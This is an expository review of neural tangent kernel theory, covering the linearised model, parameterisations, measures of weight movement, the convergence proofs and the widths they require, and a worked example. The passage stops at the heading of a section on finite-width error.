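# Do wide neural networks stay near their initialisation, and does the linearised model describe them?

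## Width, initialisation and the linearised model

The width of a neural network is the number of units in each of its hidden layers. In 2018 and 2019 several groups proved that when very wide networks are trained with small enough steps, hardly any single weight changes much, and the network's outputs follow those of a model that is linear in the weights. This model is about as easy to analyse as linear regression. The proofs concern the limit of infinite width, but real networks have finite width and are trained with whatever step size gives the best results, even if the proofs don't cover it. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write that practical networks often operate far from the limit.

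### A network and its training

The smallest useful example has one hidden layer. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. Each of the n hidden units computes a weighted sum of the input, u_j · x, and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function φ. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

f(x; θ) = v₁φ(u₁ · x) + … + v_nφ(u_n · x)

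The weights are all the u's and v's, and θ is the list of them. A deeper network has more hidden layers, and an n × n matrix of weights connects each to the next. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, the width is the number of channels. The number of weights is proportional to n in a network with one hidden layer and to n² in a deeper one, and this difference matters for measuring distance.

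Training starts from random weights θ₀, the initialisation. A loss function L scores the network's outputs on the training examples. Squared loss sums ½(f(x) − y)² over these examples, where y is the target for input x. Cross-entropy loss is the usual choice for classification. The network has one raw output, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Squared loss reaches its minimum when the outputs equal the targets, but cross-entropy has no minimum at finite logits, because scaling up the logits on a correctly classified example always lowers the loss further.

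Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps against its gradient:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t)

Here η is the learning rate. If η is too large, the loss diverges. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth path called the gradient flow, which many proofs study because it is easier to analyse. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same update as gradient descent but computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples.

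### The linearised model and the tangent kernel

Near its starting point any smooth function looks like a straight line. Applied to a network as a function of its weights, that idea gives the linearised model:

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The first term is the output before training. The second is the change in the weights multiplied by the derivatives of the output at θ₀, which stay fixed during training. For the one-hidden-layer network, the derivative with respect to v_j is φ(u_j · x), and the derivative with respect to u_j is v_jφ′(u_j · x)x. So the linearised model is linear regression on a large set of random features of the input. It is linear in θ but nonlinear in x. It omits all effects of weights changing together. If u_j and v_j both change, the real network's output contains a product of the two changes, which is missing from the linearised output.

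A second object describes how training moves the outputs. A gradient step on an example x′ shifts the weights along the gradient of the output at x′. That shift changes the output at another input x in proportion to an inner product of gradients:

Θ̂_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_t) · ∇f(x′; θ_t)

This is the empirical tangent kernel. (A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs; here two inputs count as similar if the outputs at both depend on the weights in similar ways.) Under gradient flow, for a network with a single output, the output at x changes at the rate

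df_t(x)/dt = −η Σ_i Θ̂_t(x, x_i) · ∂L/∂f(x_i)

where the sum runs over the training examples. The equation is exact at every width. It is hard to solve because Θ̂_t itself changes as the weights do.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this difficulty disappears in the infinite-width limit. As the hidden layers widen, the initial kernel converges to a fixed, non-random kernel and stays there during training. They named this limit the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. With one hidden layer and suitable scaling, the kernel is an average over n independent random units, so it converges by the law of large numbers. The limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. Papers often use "NTK" for the finite-width, or empirical, kernel too, which can be confusing because the empirical kernel varies with the random draw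 of the weights.

A constant kernel and an accurate linearised model go together because both follow from one fact, that the gradient ∇f barely changes along the path of training. The linearised model has a frozen gradient by construction, so its kernel remains Θ̂₀ throughout. It therefore obeys the equation above with Θ̂₀ in place of Θ̂_t. If the real network's kernel also stays at Θ̂₀, the two models start from the same outputs and obey the same equation, and they cannot separate. If the kernel drifts a little, they separate a little. For squared loss, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, write the solution on the training inputs in closed form. Rearranged, it reads

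f_lin(t) = y + e^(−ηΘ̂₀t)(f₀ − y)

so the initial error f₀ − y decays exponentially, quickly along the kernel's large eigenvalues and slowly along its small ones.

Nothing in that argument mentions width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, made the point by asking when a single gradient step lowers the loss substantially while leaving the gradient of the model almost unchanged. For squared loss they found a sufficient condition:

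‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖² ≪ 1

For the linearised model to describe training, the initial error times the curvature must be small compared with the squared slope. Multiplying a model's output by a large constant α, while keeping its initial value near zero, shrinks this ratio as 1/α, because the curvature grows as α and the squared slope as α². Almost any smooth model can be brought into this "lazy" or kernel regime by such scaling. Width produces the regime only under some scalings. For a network with one hidden layer, Chizat and colleagues showed that a factor of 1/√n in front of the sum over hidden units leads to lazy training as the number of units n grows. With a factor of 1/n, training remains nonlinear in the limit.

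### Three parameterisations

A parameterisation is a rule for how the initial weights, any constant multipliers and the learning rates depend on the width n. Such a rule is needed because a hidden unit adds up n numbers, and the sum would otherwise grow with n.

In the standard parameterisation, each initial weight has variance proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit, and all layers share one learning rate. In the NTK parameterisation, which Jacot and colleagues used, the weights have variance one and each layer's sum is multiplied by 1/√n. Both give the same distribution of functions at initialisation. In training, however, the factor 1/√n shrinks both the gradient with respect to a weight and the effect of changing that weight, so a given learning rate moves the function about n times less. Jacot and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 1.0, which they compared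 to a rate of 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100.

Yang and Hu (2020) proposed the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. It makes the output layer's initial contribution smaller and the first layer's steps effectively larger, so that training still changes every layer as n grows. The table gives the three rules for plain SGD, in the layer-by-layer form used in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Each cell gives the variance of the initial weights, then the multiplier. The table omits the input size because it is fixed.

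| Parameterisation | First layer | Hidden layers | Output layer | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1; 1 | 1/n; 1 | 1/n; 1 | 1/n |
| NTK | 1; 1 | 1; 1/√n | 1; 1/√n | constant |
| μP | 1/n; √n | 1/n; 1 | 1/n; 1/√n | constant |

Yang and Hu work through one training step of a one-hidden-layer network. In the NTK parameterisation, each output weight, with its multiplier, has a size of about 1/√n. The gradient that reaches a hidden unit has that size too, so the step changes each hidden activation by about 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows. The output still changes by a fixed amount, because each of the n activation changes is multiplied by an output weight of size 1/√n, and gradient descent gives the resulting contributions the same sign, so they add up to n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. In μP, the output weights have an effective size of 1/n and each activation changes by an amount of order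 one, so the total is again n × 1 × 1/n = 1. Both networks fit the data, but the hidden activations change in the limit only in μP, which is what "feature learning" means.

The standard parameterisation with a learning rate of 1/n falls on the NTK side of this divide. Yang and Hu stress that this applies to the infinite-width limit and does not contradict the feature learning people see in standard networks of finite width.

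### Prescribed and practical learning rates

An NTK-prescribed learning rate follows the kernel theory as the width n changes. In the NTK parameterisation, it is the same at every width and must stay below a threshold set by the kernel's eigenvalues. In the standard parameterisation, it shrinks as 1/n. Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* that without the factor 1/√n, the kernel's entries grow without bound as the network widens, so the learning rate has to fall to compensate. They also note that, in both parameterisations, the infinite-width rates do not closely match those people typically use.

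In practice, people keep the standard parameterisation, train at several learning rates for each width, and keep the best one. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, did this for fully connected networks on handwritten digits and for GPT-style language models. As the width n grew, the best rates fell much more slowly than 1/n, commonly at about 1/√n. Between widths 256 and 4,096, a 1/n rate falls by a factor of 16, as the theory requires, while a 1/√n rate falls by a factor of 4. If the two rates were equal at width 256, the practical one would be four times too large for the theory at width 4,096, and the mismatch would keep growing with width. Widening a network therefore brings it closer to the kernel limit only if the learning rate also falls as the theory requires.

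An earlier study of image classifiers points to the same conclusion. Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, judged learning rates by final test accuracy. For standard networks without batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training), they found that the best ratio of learning rate to batch size did not fall with width. The largest stable learning rate fell as 1/n, so past some critical width no stable learning rate gives the best ratio, even with a batch of one example.

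One difficulty is that no single learning rate suits every layer. Everett and colleagues calculate that, under common assumptions about SGD, the ideal rate for a standard network of width n falls as 1/√n in the hidden layers and as 1/n in the output layer. Using 1/n throughout makes the updates to the hidden activations vanish as width grows, while using 1/√n throughout makes the output layer's contribution explode. According to Haas and colleagues, cross-entropy loss tolerates exploding logits but squared loss does not, which partly explains why the larger rates work.

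The optimiser also complicates the comparison, because the same learning rate can move the weights by different amounts under different optimisers. Most large models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by its own recent size. Each step is then about as large as the learning rate, however small the gradient. In the hidden layers of a standard network of width n, a learning rate of 1/n moves each weight by about 1/n per step under Adam, but only about n^(−3/2) under plain SGD.

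### Three measures of distance

"The weights stay near their initialisation" can refer to at least three measures of distance. The absolute distance is the Euclidean length of the total change in the weights, ‖θ − θ₀‖. The relative distance is the absolute distance divided by the length of the initial weight vector, ‖θ₀‖. The per-weight movement is the root-mean-square change across the weights, which equals the absolute distance divided by the square root of the number of weights.

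These can behave quite differently as the network widens. Everett and colleagues list the size of the initial gradient for each kind of layer, from which we can work out how one SGD step changes an n × n hidden matrix. The entries below show only the dependence on n.

| Parameterisation and rate | Initial weight | Per-weight movement | Absolute distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
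| Standard, rate 1/n | n^(−1/2) | n^(−3/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) |
| NTK, constant rate | 1 | n^(−1) | 1 | n^(−1) |
| μP, constant rate | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) | 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| Standard, rate 1/√n | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) | 1 | n^(−1/2) |

For this matrix, the top two rows describe the same training in different units. The function changes in the same way and the relative distance is the same, but the absolute distance shrinks with width in one row and stays constant in the other. Lee and colleagues prove bounds for whole training runs that differ in the same way, with the absolute distance at most of order 1/√n in the standard parameterisation and at most a constant in the NTK parameterisation. A finding that the absolute distance did not shrink with width is therefore not evidence against the kernel theory unless the parameterisation is known.

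Per-weight movement and absolute distance have the same order in the NTK and μP rows, although the NTK network approaches the kernel regime and the μP network learns features. Per-weight movement vanishes in all four rows. The layer's outputs can still change a great deal, because the weight changes align with the activations they multiply, so n changes of size 1/n add up to a change of order one. The random initial weights are not aligned with the activations, so they must be much larger, about 1/√n, to produce an output of the same size.

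The hidden matrices hold nearly all the weights of a deep network, so the output layer could change substantially without much effect on the whole network's distance from initialisation.

### Three claims

Discussions of wide networks tend to run together three claims:

1. **Small movement.** The weights end training close to where they started, by some stated measure of distance.
2. **Agreement with the network's own linearised copy.** The trained network gives nearly the same outputs as f_lin, built from the same random θ₀ and trained in the same way.
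3. **Agreement with the infinite-width kernel.** A calculation with the NTK, which involves no particular finite network, predicts what the trained network does.

Small movement does not guarantee that a network agrees with its linearised copy, as the μP row shows for per-weight movement. Agreement depends on how far the weights travel relative to the distance over which the gradient changes, which depends on the curvature in Chizat and colleagues' ratio. Small movement is not necessary either. Lee and colleagues point out that if one trains only the output layer, the network and its linearisation are identical. The output is already linear in those weights, so they can travel any distance.

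A network can follow its linearised copy more closely than it follows the NTK's predictions, because the copy starts from the network's own random weights, while the NTK averages over all random draws. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the gap between the initial empirical kernel and the NTK shrinks as 1/√n with width n, while in their measurements the empirical kernel's drift during training shrank at closer to 1/n. At moderate widths, most of the NTK's error can therefore be present before training begins. Lee and colleagues saw this effect in a network of width 2,048, where the empirical kernel predicted training more accurately than the NTK did. Studies that compare only test accuracy are weaker evidence that a network matches either its linearised copy or the NTK, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

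Other work relies on these claims, though not always on the same one. Many proofs that gradient descent drives the training loss to zero rely on the weights moving little. They show that the weights stay in a region around θ₀ where the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is bounded away from zero, which makes the loss fall exponentially. One way of estimating uncertainty relies on the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues derive formulas for the mean and variance of a network's predictions over random initialisations, which could be used instead of training an ensemble, though they caution that the result is not generally a Bayesian posterior. Some data-attribution methods, which estimate how a prediction would change if a given example had been missing from the training set, use a linearised model because retraining the real network for every example would take too much computation. Several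 of these methods expand around the trained weights instead of the initial ones, so they depend on the network staying close to linear there.

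## What is proved for small learning rates

For small learning rates, the first two claims are theorems. Lee and colleagues proved both together for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- Training minimises squared loss by gradient descent on the whole dataset, which is a fixed, finite set of m distinct inputs.
- All hidden layers have the same width n, and the nonlinearity has a bounded slope that itself changes at a bounded rate.
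- The NTK, written as an m × m matrix over the training inputs, has a positive smallest eigenvalue λ_min.
- The learning rate, in the NTK parameterisation, is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

For large enough n, and with probability as close to one as desired over the random initialisation, three quantities then stay below a constant times 1/√n for the whole of training:

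- the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearised copy, at any given input of length at most one;
- the distance from initialisation divided by √n, or ‖θ − θ₀‖/√n;
- the change in the empirical tangent kernel on the training inputs.

The theorem bounds ‖θ − θ₀‖/√n by a quantity of order 1/√n, which allows ‖θ − θ₀‖ itself to be of order one. The weight vector may therefore travel just as far in a very wide network as in a narrower one, but this distance shrinks relative to the length of the initial weight vector, which grows with n. The version for the standard parameterisation, with a learning rate of η₀/n, gives the same bounds on the loss and the kernel. Both versions limit the length of the whole path, so the weights cannot move far away and come back.

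### What the conditions do

In the linearised model, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the kernel by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. Suppose the eigenvalues run from 1 to 9. The linearised model diverges if η exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. The theorem's threshold is slightly lower, at 2/(1 + 9) = 0.2. At that rate, each step multiplies the error component with the smallest eigenvalue by 0.8 and the one with the largest by −0.8, so the latter overshoots the target. Below the threshold, the component with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly and determines the convergence rate, which keeps the proof simple. Lee and colleagues sum the loss over the examples. If the loss is averaged over m examples instead, the threshold is m times higher.

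A positive λ_min means that the kernel can move the training outputs in every direction. This fails if two inputs are identical, because their outputs always move together. Jacot and colleagues proved that λ_min is positive when distinct inputs lie on a sphere, the nonlinearity is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer. λ_min can still be tiny, and it generally falls as the dataset grows and its points get closer together. The constants in the theorem depend on λ_min, the depth and the dataset, but not on n. The theorem therefore describes what happens as a network widens with its data held fixed, but it does not cover the case where the dataset grows too.

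The smoothness condition excludes the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. Jacot and colleagues used a similar condition but thought it only made the proof easier. The early convergence proof for ReLU networks, described below, supports this view.

The theorem combines two earlier lines of work. Jacot and colleagues had proved that the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit. Their proof uses gradient flow, takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, covers a fixed training time, and gives no rate of convergence. It is more general than the later theorem in that it does not require squared loss, only that the total push on the outputs over the training time stays bounded as the width grows. The other line began with proofs that gradient descent can bring the training loss of a sufficiently wide network to zero. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*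 (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) and *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2019) showed that the weights stay near their initial values during this training. Lee and colleagues gave a single proof of convergence and kernel stability for gradient descent with finite steps, and added the comparison with the linearised copy.

They also proved the third claim in the limit. As n goes to infinity, the trained network's output at any fixed input converges in distribution to the Gaussian computed from the infinite-width kernels.

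### Many small changes and little curvature

The proof must show how a network can fit its data when no single weight changes much. It starts with a lower bound on how far the weight vector must move. If the gradient of the output has length at most G along the way, the weight vector must move at least |f₀ − y|/G to change the output from f₀ to y. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, point out that |f₀ − y| and G are both of order one in the NTK parameterisation, so this distance cannot shrink to zero however many weights the network has.

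For the linearised model, the distance at the end of training has an exact formula, which Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) derive in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey*:

‖θ − θ₀‖² = (y − f₀)ᵀ Θ̂₀⁻¹ (y − f₀)

Here y and f₀ are the vectors of targets and initial outputs on the training set. The width n affects the distance only through the initial kernel Θ̂₀. In the NTK parameterisation, the kernel and the distance both tend to fixed limits as n grows. In the standard parameterisation, the kernel is about n times larger, which makes the distance about √n times smaller. The distance also depends on the labels. Errors along eigenvectors of the kernel with small eigenvalues require the most movement to remove.

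In a network with one hidden layer, the number of weights is proportional to n, so if the weights move a total distance of order one, each weight changes by about 1/√n. The output's derivative with respect to each weight is also about 1/√n, so each weight's change contributes about 1/n to the change in the output. These contributions have the same sign, so they add up to a change of order one.

A network in the kernel regime trains all its layers, even though no individual hidden feature changes noticeably. This is because Jacot and colleagues' formula for the NTK of a deep network has one term for the last layer and another for all the layers below it, and the term for the lower layers does not disappear in the infinite-width limit.

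Whether the gradient stays the same over a distance of order one depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Its spectral norm is the largest curvature in any direction. If this norm is at most H between θ₀ and θ, the error of the linearisation is at most ½H‖θ − θ₀‖².

Liu and colleagues show why H is small by starting with a network that has one input, n hidden units and fixed output weights v_i equal to +1 or −1:

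f = (1/√n) Σ v_i φ(w_i x)

Each w_i affects only its own hidden unit, so the mixed second derivatives are zero and the Hessian is diagonal, with entries v_i φ″(w_i x)x²/√n. Its spectral norm is the largest of these in absolute value, which is about 1/√n. But the squared length of the gradient is a sum of n terms of size 1/n, so it stays of order one. In a wider network the output depends on more units, so each unit contributes less curvature while the total slope stays about the same.

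The argument extends to deep networks, although their Hessians are no longer diagonal. Liu and colleagues bound the Hessian's spectral norm using the largest sensitivity of the output to any single hidden unit, which is about 1/√n. Up to logarithmic factors, the norm is therefore at most of order 1/√n throughout a ball of any fixed radius around θ₀. The length of the gradient depends instead on the sum of the squared sensitivities of all the units in a layer, which does not shrink as n grows. Since the weights travel a distance of order one, the second-order term vanishes in the limit of large n.

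This argument is circular so far. The weights stay inside a fixed ball only if the loss falls quickly, and the loss is guaranteed to fall quickly only if the kernel stays near its initial value, which requires the weights to stay inside the ball. Lee and colleagues resolve this by induction. Suppose the error has shrunk by at least a constant factor at every step so far. Then the step lengths shrink geometrically and their sum is bounded, so the weights are still in the ball and the kernel has moved by at most a constant times 1/√n. For large n, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is therefore still well above zero, so the error shrinks by at least the same factor at the next step.

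The last step is to bound the gap between the network and its linearised model. The gap grows at a rate proportional to the change in the kernel times the remaining error. Because the error decays exponentially, the total gap stays of order 1/√n however long training lasts.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that "lazy training" is the wrong explanation for linearity in wide networks. They reply to Chizat and colleagues that multiplying a model by a large constant amounts to dividing the targets by that constant, which leaves the model less to learn. A wide network in the NTK parameterisation starts with an error of order one, as a narrow network does, and becomes linear because its curvature falls. Both rescaling and widening satisfy Chizat and colleagues' criterion, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier analysis of networks with one hidden layer did not rely on rescaling. The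 cause of linearity matters in practice because, if it is small curvature, a wide network with the wrong structure need not become linear.

### An example with exact numbers

All of this can be checked by hand in a small case. Take a network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and the single input x = 1:

f = (1/√n) Σ u_i v_i

The 2n weights start as independent standard normal numbers. The function would be linear in x, but not in the weights. Its derivative is v_i/√n with respect to u_i and u_i/√n with respect to v_i. The kernel is the squared length of the gradient, (1/n) Σ (u_i² + v_i²), which is about 2.

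Suppose training has to raise the output by 1. In the linearised model, the shortest weight change that does this is along the gradient and has length 1/√2 (about 0.71) at every width. The initial weight vector has length √(2n), so the relative distance moved is 1/(2√n), which is 5% at n = 100 and 0.5% at n = 10,000. A typical weight starts at size one, so it moves by about 0.05 at the smaller width and 0.005 at the larger.

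The linearisation leaves out only the product of the two changes. The step changes u_i by v_i/(2√n) and v_i by u_i/(2√n), so the missing term is

(1/√n) Σ (v_i/(2√n)) (u_i/(2√n)) = f₀/(4n)

If the output starts at f₀ = 1, the linearised model predicts 2 and the real network gives 2 + 1/(4n). At n = 100 the error is 0.0025.

The general argument allows a larger error. The Hessian here has a spectral norm of exactly 1/√n, so the bound ½H‖θ − θ₀‖² equals 1/(4√n), or 0.025 at n = 100, which is ten times the true error. The bound covers the worst case, in which the weights move in the direction of greatest curvature and every product of changes has the same sign. Along the gradient, the products have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The true error can therefore be of order 1/n even when a theorem guarantees only order 1/√n.

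The drift of the kernel also has an exact form. Under gradient flow, the kernel K and the output f satisfy

K² − 4f²/n = constant

If K starts at 2 and the output rises from 1 to 2, the kernel ends at √(4 + 12/n), which is about 2 + 3/n. But before training, a random network's kernel typically differs from its infinite-width value of 2 by about 2/√n. At n = 100 this difference is about 0.2, and training adds only 0.03. In this example, the network's own linearised model therefore describes its training much better than the infinite-width kernel does.

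In the standard parameterisation, the same network is f = Σ u_i a_i, where a_i has variance 1/n. The derivative with respect to a_i is u_i, with no factor of 1/√n, and the kernel is about n + 1. The shortest weight change that raises the output by 1 now has length 1/√(n + 1), or roughly 1/√n.

| Raising the output from 1 to 2 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance, NTK parameterisation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
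| Absolute distance, standard parameterisation | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Relative distance, NTK parameterisation | 5% | 0.5% |
| Relative distance, standard parameterisation | 1% | 0.01% |
| Linearisation error, NTK parameterisation | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Kernel drift, NTK parameterisation | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Typical initial gap between the kernel and its limit, NTK parameterisation | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The two networks compute the same function at initialisation and change it in the same way, but at n = 10,000 the parameters of one move 71 times as far as those of the other.

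The relative distances also differ, for a different reason. In the standard version, nearly all the movement is in the output weights a_i, while the first-layer weights u_i account for nearly all of the initial length. At n = 100, the output weights move by about 10% of their own initial length, and the u_i hardly move. In the NTK version, the two layers share the movement equally. Lee and colleagues show that the two parameterisations train identically if the NTK version uses a suitable learning rate for each layer. With one rate for all layers, both networks still become linear as they widen, but their kernels differ. The standard kernel divided by n tends to 1 and comes entirely from the output layer, whereas each layer contributes half of the NTK version's kernel.

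The result depends on the learning rate as much as on the parameterisation. Golikov and colleagues write in their survey that the kernel keeps evolving in the standard parameterisation even at infinite width. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but the two use different learning rates. Lee and colleagues divide the rate by n, while the survey's calculation keeps it fixed as n grows, so the outputs change by order n at the very start of training.

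### Wide networks that do not become linear

The simplest way to break the argument is to apply a nonlinear function φ to the output f of a wide network whose kernel is nearly constant. The gradient of g = φ(f) is φ′(f) times the gradient of f, so the kernel of g at a single input is φ′(f)² times that of f. Training has to change f by order one, which also changes φ′(f) by order one. If φ(f) = f²/2 is applied to the output of the example above, the kernel rises from about 2 to about 8 as f goes from 1 to 2, at every large width.

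The Hessian of g contains φ″(f) times the outer product of the gradient of f with itself. The norm of that term is |φ″(f)| times the squared length of the gradient, and it does not shrink with width. The functions f and g have the same weights, and these move by the same amounts, but only f is close to linear in them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that small weight movement cannot explain why a network is linear.

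They also tested the effect by training networks with one hidden layer on 60 artificial data points in three classes, at widths from 30 to a million. The relative change of the kernel fell towards zero as the network widened when the output layer was linear, but remained large at every width when the output was nonlinear (softmax or swish).

Almost every classifier ends in a softmax, so whether the network is linear in its weights depends on whether the output is taken to be the logits or the probabilities. Liu and colleagues measured the kernels of both in the same training run. Only the logits were close to linear in the weights. Kernel theory usually treats the logits as the output and the softmax as part of the loss.

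A narrow layer inside a wide network has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues analyse a network with three hidden layers in which the middle one has a single unit, and prove that the network's curvature stays above a positive constant as the other two layers widen indefinitely. Everything the network computes passes through that unit, so widening the other layers does not dilute its contribution. When they held the outer layers at width 10,000 and varied the middle layer from 3 to 1,000 units in an experiment, the change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the middle layer's width. In their general theorem, the width of the narrowest hidden layer controls the curvature, so a network with a very wide layer can still be far from the infinite-width limit.

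### The widths that the proofs demand

The theorem applies once n is "large enough". The proof by Lee and colleagues yields an explicit condition:

n ≥ (18K³R₀/λ_min²)²

R₀ bounds the initial error, and K is a constant that depends on the depth and the dataset. The required width grows as the inverse fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. If λ_min falls by a factor of 10 and nothing else changes, the condition requires a network 10,000 times as wide.

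Other proofs spell out the dependence on the number of examples m. Golikov and colleagues go through one of the first, by Du, Zhai and colleagues (2019) in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. It concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer, squared loss and fixed output weights. Apart from a constant factor and a milder second condition, gradient flow fits the data with probability at least 1 − δ if the width exceeds

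m⁶/(λ_min⁴ δ³)

With m = 100 training examples, m⁶ is 10¹². Requiring 90% confidence multiplies that by 1,000, and a smallest eigenvalue below one raises it further. For ImageNet's roughly one million images, m⁶ is about 10³⁶. Golikov and colleagues observed in 2022 that architectures for such datasets were barely more than 10⁴ units wide.

The sixth power comes from comparing two distances. The first is how far each hidden unit's weights may move. As long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ_min/2, this distance is at most a constant times √m‖y − f₀‖/(λ_min√n). The initial error ‖y − f₀‖ adds up m examples and so grows as √m, which makes the distance about m/(λ_min√n). The second is how far the weights can move before the kernel might change by λ_min/4. A ReLU network's kernel changes when units switch on or off for some training example, and the proof rules out a change that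 large only up to a distance of about λ_min/m². For the first distance to stay below the second, √n must exceed about m³/λ_min², so n must exceed about m⁶/λ_min⁴. The dependence on δ comes from the probability estimates in the proof.

These steps are conservative. The proof bounds the error in each entry of the kernel matrix separately, then assumes that all m² errors combine in the worst possible way. It also allows the kernel to change by at most λ_min/4. Since λ_min can be thousands of times smaller than λ_max, this can be far below 1% of the kernel's size.

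*Quadratic Suffices for Over-parametrization via Matrix Chernoff Bound* (Song and Yang, 2019) lowered the requirement for the same kind of network by bounding the error of the whole matrix at once and using sharper probability inequalities. This reduced the dependence on m from m⁶ to m⁴ and made the dependence on δ logarithmic. For 100 examples, m⁴ is 10⁸, ten thousand times smaller than m⁶. Only the proof had changed, so the earlier requirement was larger than these networks need.

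These proofs show that such widths are sufficient, but none shows that narrower networks fail to converge or leave the kernel regime. As of August 2022, Golikov and colleagues knew of no further improvement by this method, but much smaller widths were already known to suffice under other assumptions. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Ji and Telgarsky (2019) that a width growing only as a power of a logarithm suffices for small test error in ReLU classifiers with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the bound of Du, Lee and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of layers, while Allen-Zhu and colleagues used a different technique to get a bound polynomial in m. Guarantees about test error can require still greater widths, such as the order m⁷ in a theorem by Arora and colleagues (2019) that the survey includes.

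Convergence does not require the kernel regime. Liu and colleagues return to the wide network with a nonlinear output, g = φ(f), whose kernel changes substantially during training. They prove that gradient descent with small steps still drives its squared loss to zero exponentially fast, provided the slope of φ stays away from zero. The kernel must remain well-conditioned, a much weaker requirement than remaining constant. Golikov and colleagues also describe work that avoids the kernel by showing that a wide enough network has no bad local minima. For one class of networks, a width equal to the number of training examples is enough. So neither reaching zero training loss at an ordinary width nor having a width below the proofs' requirements is enough to tell whether a network stayed close to its linearised copy.

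### Other architectures and second-order training

Lee and colleagues note that their proof applies to any architecture whose initial kernel converges to a limit with a positive smallest eigenvalue and whose gradient changes at a bounded rate near θ₀. Liu and colleagues prove that curvature is also small for convolutional networks and for residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. A convolutional layer connects every channel to every channel, so the argument for fully connected layers applies to the channels while the image size stays fixed. In a residual layer, the added input contributes an identity matrix to the derivatives, which does not change how they scale. The result also covers networks that mix these layer types, where the curvature again depends on the width of the narrowest layer.

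In the broadest extension that Golikov and colleagues report, Greg Yang proved in 2020 that the initial kernel converges for any network that can be written as a sequence of multiplications by random Gaussian matrices, linear combinations and nonlinearities applied to each coordinate. The class includes recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Yang and Littwin (2021) extended the result to the kernel at any later training step. These theorems assume Gaussian initial weights and concern the infinite-width limit, so they do not establish how wide a transformer has to be.

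A recent extension changes the training method. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, study networks with one hidden layer and smooth, bounded nonlinearities such as tanh. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Each step z solves

(γ_n I + ∇²L) z = −∇L

where I is the identity matrix and γ_n is a small regularising constant that keeps the system solvable. A method that makes such large, curvature-adjusted steps might seem likely to carry a network out of the linear regime. Riedl and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps it does not, if the network is wide enough. The change in each hidden unit's weights tends to zero, and the network's outputs approach those of a model with a constant kernel.

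Newton's method replaces each eigenvalue λ of the gradient descent kernel with λ/(γ + λ), where γ is the regularising constant without its dependence on width. With γ = 0.001, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 become 0.999 and 0.91, so Newton's method learns the two corresponding parts of the target at almost the same speed, whereas gradient descent learns one 100 times faster than the other. If γ is zero, the infinite-width model fits the data in one full step, because the model is linear in its weights, which makes the squared loss quadratic, and Newton's method minimises a quadratic loss in one step.

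The scaling in this work also shows that absolute distance is a poor guide to linearity. Riedl and colleagues multiply the sum over hidden units by 1/n^β, with β between ½ and 1, and prove that each unit moves by at most about 1/n^(1−β). The length of the output's gradient is about n^(½−β), which shrinks as n grows, so the weights must travel a total distance of about n^(β−½) to change the output by a fixed amount. The curvature is about n^(−β), and multiplying it by the squared distance gives a linearisation error of about n^(β−1). For β = ¾, widening the network from 100 to 10,000 units roughly triples the total distance but reduces the linearisation error to about a third.

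## How depth, data and training time change the error at finite width

The infinite-width kernel has two errors, the random gap at initialisation and the drift during training. Both shrink as the width n grows, but at different rates. Their size at a given width depends on the depth, the data, the targets and the length of training.

### The initial gap and the drift

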